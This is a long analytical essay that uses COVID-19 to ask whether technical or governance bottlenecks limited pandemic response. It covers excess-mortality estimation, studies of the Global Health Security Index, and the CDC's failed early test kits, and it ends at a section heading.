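# COVID-19 as a test of technical and governance bottlenecks in pandemic defence

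## The question, the timeline and the terms

COVID-19 is an infectious disease of the lungs and airways caused by a coronavirus, SARS-CoV-2. Doctors in Wuhan, China, noticed the first cases in December 2019, and within a few months the virus had reached almost every country. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, treated the outbreak as an international emergency from 30 January 2020 until 5 May 2023. Governments tried to control it using tests, distancing rules, masks, drugs and vaccines, with very uneven success.

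Vaccine development was the fastest part of the response. Chinese scientists shared the virus's genome, its full genetic sequence, on 11 January 2020. Two days later, researchers at the American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled the sequence of a vaccine, and the first volunteer received it 63 days after that, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. Regulators authorised the first vaccines before the end of the year. By then, countries had recorded 1,824,590 deaths, according to AJMC's *A Timeline of COVID-19 Developments in 2020* (2021). The deadliest year of the pandemic came after the first vaccines were authorised.

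Nearly all of the pandemic's deaths came after the day Moderna settled its vaccine design, but they were not necessarily preventable. The vaccine still had to be made and shown to be safe, and some of that wait was unavoidable with the science of 2020. The question is how much of the damage came from a lack of tools, and how much from the institutions that had to approve, fund, share, explain or use the tools that did exist. The answer affects how to prepare for the next pandemic. It also interests people in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from advanced AI systems, because they have to divide their effort between technical research and work on institutions.

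### From the first genome to Omicron

The CDC, the US public health agency, dates the news of the genome to 10 January, when Edward Holmes of the University of Sydney posted online that it would soon be released. It was already 11 January in China, so both dates are in use.

- 10 January 2020: Holmes announces the release of the first SARS-CoV-2 genome.
- 13 January 2020: Moderna and the National Institutes of Health settle their vaccine's sequence.
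- 20 January 2020: The United States reports its first case, in Washington State.
- 30 January 2020: WHO declares an international public health emergency.
- 12 February 2020: The CDC acknowledges problems with the test kits it has sent to state laboratories.
- 11 March 2020: WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic.
- 16 March 2020: The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine.
- 23 March 2020: The British government announces a national lockdown.
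- 3 April 2020: The CDC advises the American public to wear cloth face coverings.
- 16 June 2020: The British RECOVERY trial announces that a cheap steroid, dexamethasone, reduces deaths.
- 9 November 2020: Pfizer reports that its vaccine appears about 90% effective.
- 2 December 2020: Britain authorises the Pfizer vaccine.
- 8 December 2020: Britain gives the first dose outside a clinical trial.
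- 11 December 2020: The US Food and Drug Administration permits emergency use of the Pfizer vaccine.
- 24 February 2021: Ghana receives the first shipment from COVAX, the international scheme to buy vaccines and share them among countries.
- May 2021: WHO lists the variant later called Delta as a variant of concern.
- 26 November 2021: WHO does the same for Omicron.

People who lived through the early weeks already suspected that institutions were the slow part of the response. In its briefing of 11 March, which *Force majeure impact on citizen science* reproduces, WHO complained of "alarming levels of inaction" as well as the spread of the virus. That December, Fortune (2020) called February "largely wasted" and said it was probably the month that mattered most for governments and health agencies. Such judgements are easy to make after a crisis, and testing them requires some definitions.

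### Two kinds of bottleneck

A technical bottleneck is a delay or failure that arises because no working tool or knowledge exists yet. In January 2020, nobody had a vaccine against SARS-CoV-2, and no government order could have produced one by February. A governance bottleneck is a delay or failure in deciding, authorising, funding, organising, sharing or winning trust when a workable tool or measure exists. One example is a vaccine left in a freezer because the health ministry has hired nobody to inject it.

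Several bottlenecks usually operate together, and they do not all matter equally. The binding constraint is the limit whose relaxation would have improved the outcome most at a given time and place. Take an imaginary country of 10 million adults. Manufacturers can supply full courses of vaccine for 8 million of them, clinics can deliver courses to 5 million, and 6 million are willing to accept one. The smallest number sets the ceiling:

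people protected = min(made, delivered, accepted) = min(8, 5, 6) = 5 million

Delivery binds here. Another vaccine factory would protect nobody. New clinics with room for 3 million more people would protect only 1 million more, because at 6 million the supply of willing people runs out and acceptance becomes the binding constraint. (Even 5 million is optimistic: if many of the willing live far from the clinics, the true figure is lower.)

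Now suppose that delivery and acceptance both stand at 5 million. Neither more clinics nor more persuasion would help alone, but together they could protect up to 3 million more people, at which point manufacturing becomes the limit. There is no single correct way to divide those 3 million between poor delivery and distrust, which is a good reason to be wary of any account that splits a death toll into causes adding up to 100%.

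By 8 December 2021, a year after the first dose, about 69% of people in high-income countries had received a full course of vaccine, against under 4% in low-income countries (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022, *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*). The paper attributes the shortfall in poorer countries chiefly to supply: richer countries had taken a larger share, manufacturers had missed their contracts with COVAX, and doses arrived unpredictably, sometimes close to expiry. It treats reluctance to accept the vaccine as a separate problem that many countries had. A campaign to persuade doubters could therefore have been the best use of money in one country and close to useless in another.

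None of the three numbers belongs wholly to one kind of bottleneck, either. Doses may be short because nobody yet knows how to run the process at scale, or because nobody ordered the factory in time. If a laboratory sends out a test that does not work, the chemical fault looks technical, but it may have occurred because managers let staff skip a check. If a drug trial starts two months late, nobody knows whether the drug works until the trial ends, so the missing knowledge is a technical problem, but a regulator's demand for more paperwork may have caused the delay.

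In such cases, "whoever is in charge" means competent people with adequate powers in every relevant post, working with the scientific knowledge of the day. Any delay that would have remained under them is technical, and the rest is governance. The faulty test counts as a governance failure if other laboratories had a working test at the time. For the late trial, the months that doctors need to recruit patients and follow them are technical, while the two months of paperwork are governance, unless the paperwork revealed a real danger.

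This rule tends to classify every failure as a governance failure, because it is easy to imagine competent people succeeding at anything. The best safeguard is to look for someone who did the thing at the time, such as another country's laboratory or regulator, and to be much less confident in blaming governance where nobody did. If a tool was missing in 2020 because no funder had paid for the research in 2010, the bottleneck in 2020 was technical. The funding decision was also a governance failure, but it was made in 2010, and no official in office in 2020 could have undone it in time.

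### Counting the dead

Comparing bottlenecks across countries requires a common measure of harm, and the number of deaths that governments reported as COVID-19 is a poor one. Some countries counted only people who died in hospital. Some counted only people who had tested positive, so countries that did little testing reported few COVID-19 deaths. Many poorer countries do not register all deaths. According to WHO's *Global health gains face threat of reversal* (2026), only one third of countries meet WHO standards for high-quality mortality data.

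Epidemiologists therefore prefer excess mortality: deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier years. The sum is simple, and dividing it by the expected number gives a percentage, the P-score, that allows comparison between large and small countries:

excess deaths = recorded deaths − expected deaths

P-score = 100 × (recorded deaths − expected deaths) / expected deaths

The United States had roughly 480,000 excess deaths in 2020, against 350,000 confirmed COVID-19 deaths, according to Our World in Data's *Excess mortality during the Coronavirus pandemic (COVID-19)*. Excess deaths include people who died of the virus without a diagnosis and people who died of something else because the hospital was full. The excess count can also be lower than the confirmed count, because lockdowns may have prevented some deaths from influenza and road accidents, and some people who died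 of COVID-19 would have died of another illness soon afterwards.

WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) estimates 22.1 million excess deaths worldwide from 2020 to 2023, with an uncertainty interval of 20.6 to 23.6 million. Countries reported 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths over the same years. The worst year was 2021, with 10.4 million excess deaths, 17.9% above the expected level. In 2020 there was nearly one additional excess death for every reported COVID-19 death, and by 2023 there were about nine, largely because countries had stopped testing. The reported figures alone therefore made the pandemic appear to fade faster than it did.

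*Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories*, which presents the results of the Global Burden of Disease Study 2023, gives a lower figure of 18.0 million. This figure counts only people who died of COVID-19 itself, after correcting death records that had named the wrong cause. Subtracting it from WHO's 22.1 million does not give a reliable count of indirect deaths, because the two methods differ too much. A machine-learning model that The Economist built for 223 countries and regions puts excess deaths at two to four times the confirmed count, according to Our World in Data. With 7 million confirmed deaths, that means roughly 14 to 28 million. The central estimates of WHO and the Global Burden of Disease Study, 18 to 22 million, fall within that range, and each is at least two and a half times the confirmed count.

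It is harder to settle how much of the gap comes from missed COVID-19 cases and how much from indirect harm. In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) subtracted officially reported COVID-19 deaths from excess deaths in 59 countries. Almost no excess remained in advanced economies, but in the median emerging economy deaths were still about 10% above the expected level in 2020 and 2021. They read this mainly as a sign of disrupted health care, but their method cannot separate that from COVID-19 deaths that went undiagnosed in countries that tested little. Their sample also leans towards richer countries because it includes only countries with complete monthly records.

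Estimates of excess mortality depend on the expected number of deaths, which nobody can observe. Our World in Data once used the average of 2015 to 2019, then switched to a projection from those years because a growing and ageing population has more deaths each year even without a pandemic. The choice of baseline can determine whether a study finds any excess. For 2024, the Norwegian Institute of Public Health found no excess mortality in Norway, using reference years that included 2023, when deaths were unusually high. *Excess all-cause mortality in Norway in 2024* (White, Nygaard and colleagues, 2025) used only 2010 to 2019 and found 2,898 excess deaths, or 7.0%. The 2010 to 2019 baseline is more sensible for measuring the toll of the pandemic because the other treats a pandemic year as normal, although a projection becomes less reliable the further it runs from its data.

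Excess mortality estimates also depend on population figures. After New Zealand's statistics office revised its population estimates downwards, the country's estimated excess mortality for 2020 to 2023 rose by 1.3 percentage points to 2.0% (95% confidence interval 0.5% to 3.3%), according to *Estimating excess mortality during the Covid-19 pandemic in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2025). That is still very low by international standards, but a difference of one or two percentage points between countries is weak evidence of which government did better.

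### What would have happened otherwise

The expected number of deaths is already a small counterfactual, a modelled account of what would have happened if one thing had been different. Claims about bottlenecks rely on more speculative counterfactuals. To claim that a delay led to more deaths, we have to compare the deaths that occurred with a model's estimate of the deaths that would have occurred without the delay.

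Watson and colleagues show how researchers build one. They began with a standard epidemic model that moves people between states: susceptible, exposed, infectious, recovered and, as immunity fades, susceptible again. For each of 185 countries and territories they adjusted the model until its deaths matched the recorded ones. From the fit they inferred how readily the virus was spreading at each date, a quantity they write as R_t: the average number of people whom one infected person would infect if nobody had any immunity. Because R_t comes from actual deaths, it silently includes the effect of lockdowns, masks and ordinary caution. Then they ran the model again with the same R_t and no vaccines:

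deaths averted = modelled deaths without vaccines − modelled deaths with vaccines

The estimate depends on the assumption that R_t would have been the same without vaccines. Without them, frightened people would probably have stayed at home more and governments would have kept restrictions for longer, which would have lowered R_t and made the true number of deaths averted smaller than the estimate. More infections might also have produced different variants, better or worse. Watson and colleagues did not adjust for any of this, on the ground that nobody could predict it. That is defensible, but their uncertainty interval therefore covers the fit of the model and not how the public would have behaved. The estimate also depends on which death count is used. For the first year, it is 14.4 million deaths averted if the model is fitted to reported deaths and 19.8 million if it is fitted to excess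 deaths.

They also modelled a world in which every country had reached the vaccination targets that COVAX and WHO set for the end of 2021, multiplying each lagging country's actual vaccination rate by a constant large enough to meet the target. This assumes that the extra doses were available, delivered and accepted. The model therefore estimates the effect of missing the targets, but it doesn't show whether supply, delivery or acceptance was the binding constraint in any one country.

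## Did the Global Health Security Index predict which countries would do well?

In October 2019, two months before doctors in Wuhan noticed the first COVID-19 cases, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security (GHS) Index. It scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. The United States ranked first and Britain second. Within a year, both had lost far more people to COVID-19 than many countries ranked well below them, and a popular conclusion was that the best-prepared countries had done worst.

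The Global Health Security Index covers laboratories, hospital beds and emergency plans, as well as the quality of government, so comparing its scores with COVID-19 outcomes could help show which bottlenecks mattered. If well-equipped countries fared no better than the rest, equipment was probably not what held most of them back. If countries with high scores had fewer deaths, it would help to know which parts of the score were linked to the difference.

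### What the Index measures

Researchers scored each country for the 2019 edition by answering 140 questions and grouping the answers into 85 sub-indicators, 34 indicators and six categories, according to *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic*. The categories are prevention, detection, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", which covers government effectiveness, political stability, inequality, infrastructure and public confidence in the government. Each indicator has a weight. Immunisation, for example, makes up 19.5% of the prevention score, and biosafety makes up 16.1%.

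The scores come from public documents, such as laws, published plans and official statistics. The index's makers invited governments to check the data, but only 16 replied. The method is open, so anyone can dispute a score. However, a country gets no credit for a laboratory network that its ministry never wrote about, and it can get points for a response plan that no minister has read.

### Why the first results pointed the wrong way

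Researchers usually test such an index with a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. If preparedness saves lives, the correlation between scores and deaths should be negative. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) compared scores with the deaths per million that countries reported in the first half of 2020 and found a positive correlation of 0.31. Several other early studies had similar results.

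Reported deaths were a bad measure of how well countries did, because countries that fail to record most of their deaths also tend to have low scores. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (Markovic, Salom and colleagues, 2022) found that high-scoring countries also had older populations and earlier epidemics. In its data from 85 countries, the apparent harm from a high score almost disappeared once the models accounted for age and the date of the first outbreak.

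Results also depended on when a study's data ended. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared scores with deaths per head in Britain and the major EU countries. Early in the pandemic the correlation was 0.52. By the end of 2020 it had vanished, and by July 2021 it was −0.55. Death tolls in the spring of 2020 depended heavily on where the virus had arrived first, which preparedness could do little about. The early studies are therefore poor evidence that preparation failed, let alone did harm.

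### A better test that still found no link

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, avoided most of these problems and still found no sign that the index predicted which countries would do well. They used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, covering 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. They split the death toll into infections per head and the infection-fatality ratio (the share of infected people who die), because a country might be good at preventing infections but bad at treating them, or the reverse.

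The researchers first adjusted for background conditions. For infections, these included season, altitude, population density and income. For fatality, they included age, body weight, smoking, air pollution and income. Age alone accounted for about 47% of the variation in fatality between countries. The researchers then compared the remaining variation with 28 measures of preparedness, health care, government and society, one at a time. Because testing 28 measures is likely to produce at least one false positive, they divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 28 and accepted only results with a p-value below 0.0018.

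Neither the Index nor any of its categories was linked to how well countries did. "We tortured the data looking for a relationship," Joseph Dieleman, one of the researchers, told the news site Devex (*How did pandemic preparedness measures get it so wrong?*). In the same test, however, the share of people who say most people can be trusted accounted for 16.5% of the variation in infections, and trust in government for 7.4%. Countries with less corruption also had fewer infections, although that link was smaller. Among middle- and high-income countries, those with more trust and less corruption had vaccinated more people by September 2021. People in less corrupt countries also cut their movements more, judging by smartphone data.

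Bollyky and colleagues used these links to estimate that the world would have had 12.9% fewer infections (uncertainty interval 5.7% to 17.8%) if every country had at least as much trust in government as Denmark. If every country matched Denmark's trust between people, the reduction would have been 40.3% (24.3% to 51.4%). These estimates hold only if trust itself caused the difference, which the study could not show. Low trust between people goes together with inequality and corruption, and a country cannot raise trust to Danish levels while the rest of its society stays the same. Neither kind of trust was linked to fatality. About 61% of the variation in infections remained unexplained even after accounting for all the background conditions.

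There is also a reason to be careful with the null result for the Index. Rich countries score higher, and the study removed the effect of income from infections and fatality without also removing it from the Index. In a simple linear model, that shrinks any true link:

estimated link = true link × (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the Index and income. With a correlation of 0.7, the estimate would be about half the true size, and a modest link could easily miss a strict threshold. The same applies to every other measure that rises with income, including government effectiveness, for which the study also found no significant link.

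### Comparing like with like

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, used a single outcome, excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, for 183 countries. Three of the eight authors worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, so they had an interest in the answer, but their method is simple enough to check. To allow for age they calculated a comparative mortality ratio (CMR) for each country:

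CMR = excess deaths / Σᵢ (uᵢ × pᵢ)

pᵢ is the number of people in age group i in the country, and uᵢ is the death rate from COVID-19 among Americans of that age. The sum is the number of deaths the country would have had if its people had died at the same rate as Americans of their age. A ratio above 1 means the country had more deaths than that.

Take an invented country of one million people, with 800,000 under 50, 150,000 aged 50 to 69 and 50,000 aged 70 or over. Suppose that the American death rates for these groups were 0.2, 3 and 20 per 1,000 (also invented, to keep the sums easy). Then

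expected deaths = 160 + 450 + 1,000 = 1,610

If the country had 2,415 excess deaths, its ratio would be 2,415 / 1,610 = 1.5. An older country of the same size might have 600,000, 250,000 and 150,000 people in the three age groups, so its expected deaths would be 120 + 750 + 3,000 = 3,870. If it had 2,709 excess deaths, its ratio would be 0.7. The older country would have more excess deaths per 1,000 people (2.7 against 2.4), but less than half as many relative to the number expected for its age structure.

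High-scoring countries tend to have older populations, so adjusting for age changes the result considerably. Before the adjustment, the correlation between the Index and excess deaths per head was +0.11, which is too weak to distinguish from zero. Afterwards it was −0.39. With income held constant, a score five points higher on the Index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. The journal later published a correction to the paper, whose abstract and results section give slightly different confidence intervals for that difference (−0.35 to −0.08 and −0.37 to −0.06), though both exclude zero. Even taken at face value, a correlation of −0.39 means that the Index accounts for only about 15% of the variation between countries.

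One weakness of the adjustment is that it applies the American pattern of risk by age to every country. Ledesma and colleagues tried 21 other countries as the reference and the ratios barely changed, but all 21 were in Europe, North America or north-east Asia. Some evidence suggests that risk rises less steeply with age in poorer countries. If so, the adjustment underestimates expected deaths in young, poor countries and overstates their ratios.

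A bigger problem is that the result depends on the source of the death estimates, which was IHME for the figures above. When Ledesma and colleagues repeated the analysis with estimates from WHO and The Economist, the change in the ratio for five points on the Index was 0.07 and 0.01 respectively, neither reliably different from zero. The estimates diverge most in countries that score below 40, where IHME's figures are generally two to three times WHO's. For most of these countries, all three groups rely on statistical models. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the WHO and Economist models depend too much on reported deaths, which are far too low in such places. They may be right, since post-mortem studies in Africa have found about ten COVID-19 deaths for each one reported. But IHME's model also has to predict deaths from other facts about a country. If those facts include wealth or the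 quality of health care, the model itself produces some of the correlation with the Index.

The WHO and Economist figures also do not support the popular claim that countries with high scores did worse. In those data, they did about as well as countries with low scores.

### How much of the link is income?

Wealth is the most obvious rival explanation. Rich countries can afford laboratories, and they can also afford vaccines, home working and sick pay. In May 2024, Dieleman, Hulland, Bollyky and colleagues objected to such research in the journal that had published Ledesma's paper, writing in their title that tests of preparedness measures "must properly account for national income". Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2024) responded the following month in *Authors' reply to 'assessments of the performance of pandemic preparedness measures'*.

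How a study adjusts for income can matter as much as whether it does. An extra $10,000 a year per person makes a large difference to a country that starts at $1,000 but little difference to one that starts at $60,000. A straight-line adjustment in dollars treats the two increases as equal. If deaths fall steeply at low incomes and then level off, this adjustment misses part of the effect of income, which is then wrongly attributed to the Index. The usual remedy is to use the logarithm of income, which measures proportional differences. *Covid-19 related excess mortality* (2026) plots age-adjusted excess deaths against the logarithm of income and finds that deaths clearly decline as income rises, with some sign of flattening among the richest countries.

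Ledesma's 2023 paper does not mention using a logarithm for income. A later paper from the same researchers, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024), controls for the logarithm of income, averaged over 2015 to 2019. The link between scores and deaths still went from positive to null when they corrected for undercounting, then to negative when they also corrected for age. So the choice of income scale does not explain the whole result, although the later paper also depends on uncertain death estimates.

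Jang and colleagues split their 59 countries into advanced and emerging economies and looked within each group, rather than adjusting for income with an equation. Across all 59, countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. Within the groups the correlation was weaker, and in most years it was not statistically significant in either. The advanced economies had higher scores (57.9 on average, against 47.4) and lower excess mortality, which is enough to produce an overall correlation even if the Index did not predict excess mortality among similar countries.

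This is good evidence that much of the correlation reflects a general difference between richer and poorer countries, but weaker evidence that preparedness made no difference. Splitting 59 countries into two small groups makes a modest effect hard to detect. Countries also use their income to pay for clinics and surveillance, so adjusting for income removes some of the benefit of preparedness along with the other benefits of wealth. The unadjusted figures probably overstate the effect of preparedness, and the adjusted ones may understate it.

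### Why islands are different

Most of these studies analysed islands and continental countries together, but Boyd, Baker and Wilson separated them in *The Global Health Security Index*. Of the 194 jurisdictions with a 2019 score, they analysed 47 islands and 142 others, using age-standardised excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 and controlling for income and corruption. Higher scores were clearly associated with fewer deaths outside the islands, but not on them. Mean excess mortality was 59 per 100,000 on the islands and 193 elsewhere.

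The model uses the cube root of excess mortality, so the same difference in Index score corresponds to a larger difference in deaths where mortality is higher. Ten more points are associated with a cube root about 0.46 lower. For a continental country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000, the cube root would fall from 4.64 to 4.18, which corresponds to 73 deaths per 100,000, or about 27 fewer. For a country starting at 300, the difference is about 58 fewer. The model accounts for 48% of the variation among 128 continental jurisdictions, but part of that is due to income and corruption, which the model also includes.

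Islands differ because their governments can keep a virus out. Nearly everyone arrives through a few airports and harbours, where officials can turn travellers away or quarantine them. If that works, hospital beds and contact tracers hardly matter, because there are few patients to treat or trace. New Zealand closed its border in March 2020 and eliminated the virus for long periods. *Global health 2050* compared excess mortality over the whole emergency in 123 countries with populations above five million, and New Zealand's was the lowest, at under 1%. Taiwan had begun a serious response by 24 January 2020, according to the same report. The Index has no score for Taiwan, so Taiwan cannot have affected any of these correlations, although it often appears in arguments about the Index.

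Being an island gives a government the option of keeping the virus out, but the government still has to act on it. Britain counts as an island in Boyd's study, yet its government did not close the border early or try to eliminate the virus, and it was late with other measures too. How a government used its geography seems to have mattered a good deal. Boyd and colleagues cite their earlier study of 193 countries, *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (2025), which found a strong relationship between an explicit policy of exclusion or elimination and low excess mortality.

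The Index gave no credit for closing borders. Its indicator for trade and travel restrictions awarded points to countries that had not recently imposed them over a disease threat, in keeping with international norms before the pandemic. In Ledesma's data, that indicator had almost no correlation with deaths (0.04). For an island in early 2020, the bottleneck was often the decision to close the border, which required no new technology.

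### Government or laboratories?

Ledesma and colleagues also tested the parts of the Index separately. For several of them, the table shows the correlation with the comparative mortality ratio and the change in the ratio associated with a five-point higher score, before and after adjusting for income.

| Part of the Index | Correlation | Change per 5 points | Change per 5 points, adjusted for income |
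|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole Index | −0.39 | −0.29 | −0.21 |
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Capacity of clinics and hospitals | −0.41 | −0.18 | −0.10 |
| Public confidence in government | −0.37 | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| Trust in medical and health advice | −0.22 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| Laboratory strength and quality | −0.14 | −0.06 | −0.05 |

Government effectiveness means how well a government makes policy and carries it out. Based on the squared correlations, it accounts for about 36% of the variation between countries, compared with 2% for laboratories. Some of the items that sound most practical had even weaker correlations, such as emergency response operations at −0.03.

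Income does not explain the result in this table, since the figure for government effectiveness is the same before and after the adjustment. Hindsight does not seem to explain it either. The main analysis used the 2021 edition of the Index, which was scored when people already knew how governments had handled the pandemic, but the results were nearly identical with the 2019 edition. The broader risk environment was also the only category whose link held when Ledesma and colleagues switched to the WHO and Economist data. Boyd and colleagues, who controlled for both income and corruption, found that outside the islands it had the strongest relationship with deaths.

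Other findings complicate the case. Jang's advanced and emerging economies differed most on the risk environment category (76.0 against 59.6), so it is very hard to separate good government from wealth. Bollyky and colleagues found no significant link for government effectiveness, although their method tends to hide anything that rises with income. The table only partly supports their best predictor, trust. After adjustment for income, the link for confidence in government mostly remains, while the link for trust in health advice nearly disappears.

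Laboratories may still have mattered. In Jang's analysis of 2021, early detection, the category that includes laboratories, was the only one besides the risk environment with a significant link to lower mortality. The laboratory score is also based on documents, and a crude measure of something useful will correlate weakly with results. The more cautious reading is that documented laboratory capacity predicted little, while a government's general ability to get things done predicted a fair amount. This is consistent with many countries having tools they could not use, but a correlation across countries cannot show which failure was the main constraint in any one of them.

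### Necessary but not sufficient?

Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023) argue in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* that prediction is the wrong test of such indices, because their purpose is to find gaps that a country should fill, such as a shortage of epidemiologists. In their view, the capacities that the indices measure are necessary but not sufficient for a good response, because somebody still has to use them well. A single death total also hides variation within a country's response, since a government may do badly in the first wave and well with vaccines, or protect some groups and neglect others. They add that countries can hold one another to a promise to build laboratories, but not to a promise to have good leaders.

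The argument that capacity is necessary but not sufficient is reasonable, but it means that no disaster in a high-scoring country can count against the Index. The claim that capacity is necessary is easier to test, because it implies that countries without capacity should do badly. Bollyky and colleagues say that this is false, and name Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic as countries with low scores, few infections and low fatality for their circumstances.

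These examples are not very convincing. The Philippines and the Dominican Republic are islands by Boyd's definition, so their geography may have helped them. Burundi is in a region where records are so poor that modellers have had to estimate excess deaths for almost every country. Vietnam is a better example, since it has long land borders and a modest reputation for preparedness, and it was good at preventing infections until late 2021. But a high share of infected people there died, which is roughly what Stoto and colleagues would expect of a country with good control measures and limited medical capacity. Medical capacity seems unnecessary while a government can keep the virus out, but much more useful once the virus is spreading.

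No study here that corrected for undercounting and age supports the claim that the most prepared countries did worst. That claim came from reported deaths, without correction for age and often from the first wave alone. The milder claim that the Index predicted nothing still appears in print. *The Inequality–Pandemic Cycle*, a 2026 article in the New England Journal of Medicine by Kavanagh, Stiglitz and colleagues, states that studies have found no association between preparedness measures and outcomes. That was a fair summary in 2022. Since then, several studies have found an association, either among non-island countries or across all countries, though it is modest, partly explained by income, and sensitive to how researchers estimate deaths in countries that do not record them.

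The United States had the highest Index score in the world, but 40 of the 57 high-income countries in Ledesma's study had a lower comparative mortality ratio than it did, and 16 had a higher one. Iceland, Australia and New Zealand were among the best four. The result for one country cannot show whether the Index predicted outcomes across all 183. The United States' Index score for risk environment, which ranked only 30th of the 57, was also a warning. Ledesma and colleagues blame the country's poor result on differing state policies, mixed messages to the public, and early rules that kept laboratories from putting tests into use.

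## The failed first coronavirus test in the United States

The CDC confirmed the first American case of COVID-19 on 20 January 2020 with a test its scientists had designed that month. For more than five weeks afterwards, very few other laboratories in the country could test patients, even though the United States ranked first in the GHS Index. The test kits that the CDC sent to state and local public health laboratories in early February failed in most of them, and other laboratories needed federal permission to use their own tests.

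### How a PCR test works

The CDC's test relies on the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to detect. Coronaviruses store their genes as RNA, so an enzyme first turns any RNA in the sample into DNA. A machine then heats and cools the mixture dozens of times, and each cycle can double the number of copies:

copies after n cycles = copies at the start × 2ⁿ

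Ten molecules can become about 340 billion in 35 cycles. The primers are short strands of DNA that determine what the machine copies by attaching to either end of that stretch. The probe, another short strand, attaches between them and carries a dye and a second chemical that stops the dye from glowing. As the enzyme copies the stretch, it cuts up the probe and frees the dye, so the mixture glows more brightly with each cycle. The CDC counted a target as present if the glow crossed a set level within 40 cycles.

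Laboratories check these ingredients with a positive control, which contains the viral sequence and should always glow, and a negative control, usually purified water, which should never glow. If the water glows, either stray copies of the sequence have contaminated the ingredients or the primers and probe are reacting with one another. One person walking from a room with positive control material into a room with the ingredients could have carried enough contamination to spoil the CDC's kits, according to the *Summary of the Findings* (2020) by the Office of the General Counsel at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees both the CDC and the FDA.

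The CDC's test had three sets of primers and probes, N1, N2 and N3, for three stretches of the same viral gene. N1 and N2 matched only the new virus. N3 matched a wider family of coronaviruses, as a backup in case the new one mutated. A patient was positive only if all three glowed, and the result was inconclusive if only one or two did. A faulty N3 could therefore have made nearly every negative result inconclusive, but it would not have caused false positives. The HHS lawyers found no sign that any patient received a wrong result, because laboratories have to try a new kit on controls before using it on patients, and the kits failed at that stage.

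### From design to shipment

The job of designing the test went to a CDC research laboratory that had never manufactured a kit. It had nine staff in January 2020, only three of them full-time employees, according to BuzzFeed News. Its head, Stephen Lindstrom, had built successful influenza tests in another CDC laboratory. He asked for about 20 extra people and got about 13, some part-time, according to *CDC’s Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure*, a 2023 audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General.

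On 13 January, WHO published instructions for a test by German researchers. The Washington Post's *The CDC’s failed race to roll out a virus test* (2020) reports that scientists in Thailand were using them within hours, and several experts told the newspaper that the CDC should have used them too. But ProPublica's *Inside the Fall of the CDC* reports that Lindstrom's team had almost finished its own test by then, and commercial laboratories in Europe later had similar faults that delayed testing in at least nine countries. The CDC's decision to build its own test was reasonable. Its bigger mistake was having no second test in reserve. Thailand already had a working test when it adopted the WHO one, and kept both.

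The CDC had no patient samples at first, so it needed synthetic fragments of the virus to check its test. Outside companies would have taken ten days or more to supply them, so Lindstrom asked the CDC's in-house manufacturing laboratory to make the fragments as well as the primers and probes. That laboratory normally kept the two jobs apart to avoid contamination, and it agreed reluctantly, under strict rules of separation. It delivered the bulk ingredients to Lindstrom's laboratory for quality checks on 28 January, and a third CDC laboratory put them into vials the next day. The finished kits left for the distribution warehouse on 2 February, before the final quality check. The FDA authorised the test on 4 February, one day after receiving the complete application.

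Lindstrom's staff had two warnings about the kits. On 3 February they checked two lots, and in one of them N3 gave a positive result with plain water. They set that lot aside and released the other, although both had passed through the same rooms. On 6 February they ran the last check, this time with the correct procedure, and found that the kit could fail 33% of the time. The CDC neither recalled the kits nor warned the laboratories, according to an internal review that NPR obtained (*CDC Report*, 2020). Nobody had set a pass mark, so the decision fell to Lindstrom. ProPublica reports that the same kit passed when his staff tested it again the next day.

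NPR's sources thought there had been time to hold the kits back, whereas ProPublica reported that they were already in transit. The lawyers' chronology supports ProPublica, since kits had gone to 33 states by 6 February. A warning would still have taken little effort, but it would not have saved much time, because the state laboratories found the fault themselves by 8 February and most of the delay came after that.

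### Three weeks of repairs

By 12 February, 26 public health laboratories had reported trouble with N3, and a few soon reported trouble with N1 too. Many asked whether they could ignore N3. Lindstrom and a colleague replied that the FDA would never agree, according to an official at the laboratories' professional association. Federal officials later told The Washington Post that the FDA would have considered it. The CDC tried to make a new N3 instead, but the replacements also failed. On 26 February, 18 days after the first complaints, the FDA told laboratories that they could drop N3.

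The test turned out not to need N3. When CDC scientists reanalysed 2,437 specimens for *US CDC Real-Time Reverse Transcription PCR Panel*, N1 and N2 alone gave the same positive and negative results as all three components together. The FDA reasonably wanted data of this kind before changing the test, and the CDC had fewer specimens to analyse in the second week of February. But the CDC only began to consider such contingency plans on 15 February, a week after the complaints started. An earlier decision to drop N3 would have let most of the laboratories start testing, though not the six to nine that also had trouble with N1.

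The FDA assumed that dozens of laboratories were using the test kits until news reports suggested otherwise, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022). On 21 February the CDC told the FDA that only seven were using them, and that these seven and the CDC's own laboratory in Atlanta were meeting the country's needs.

### Competing diagnoses

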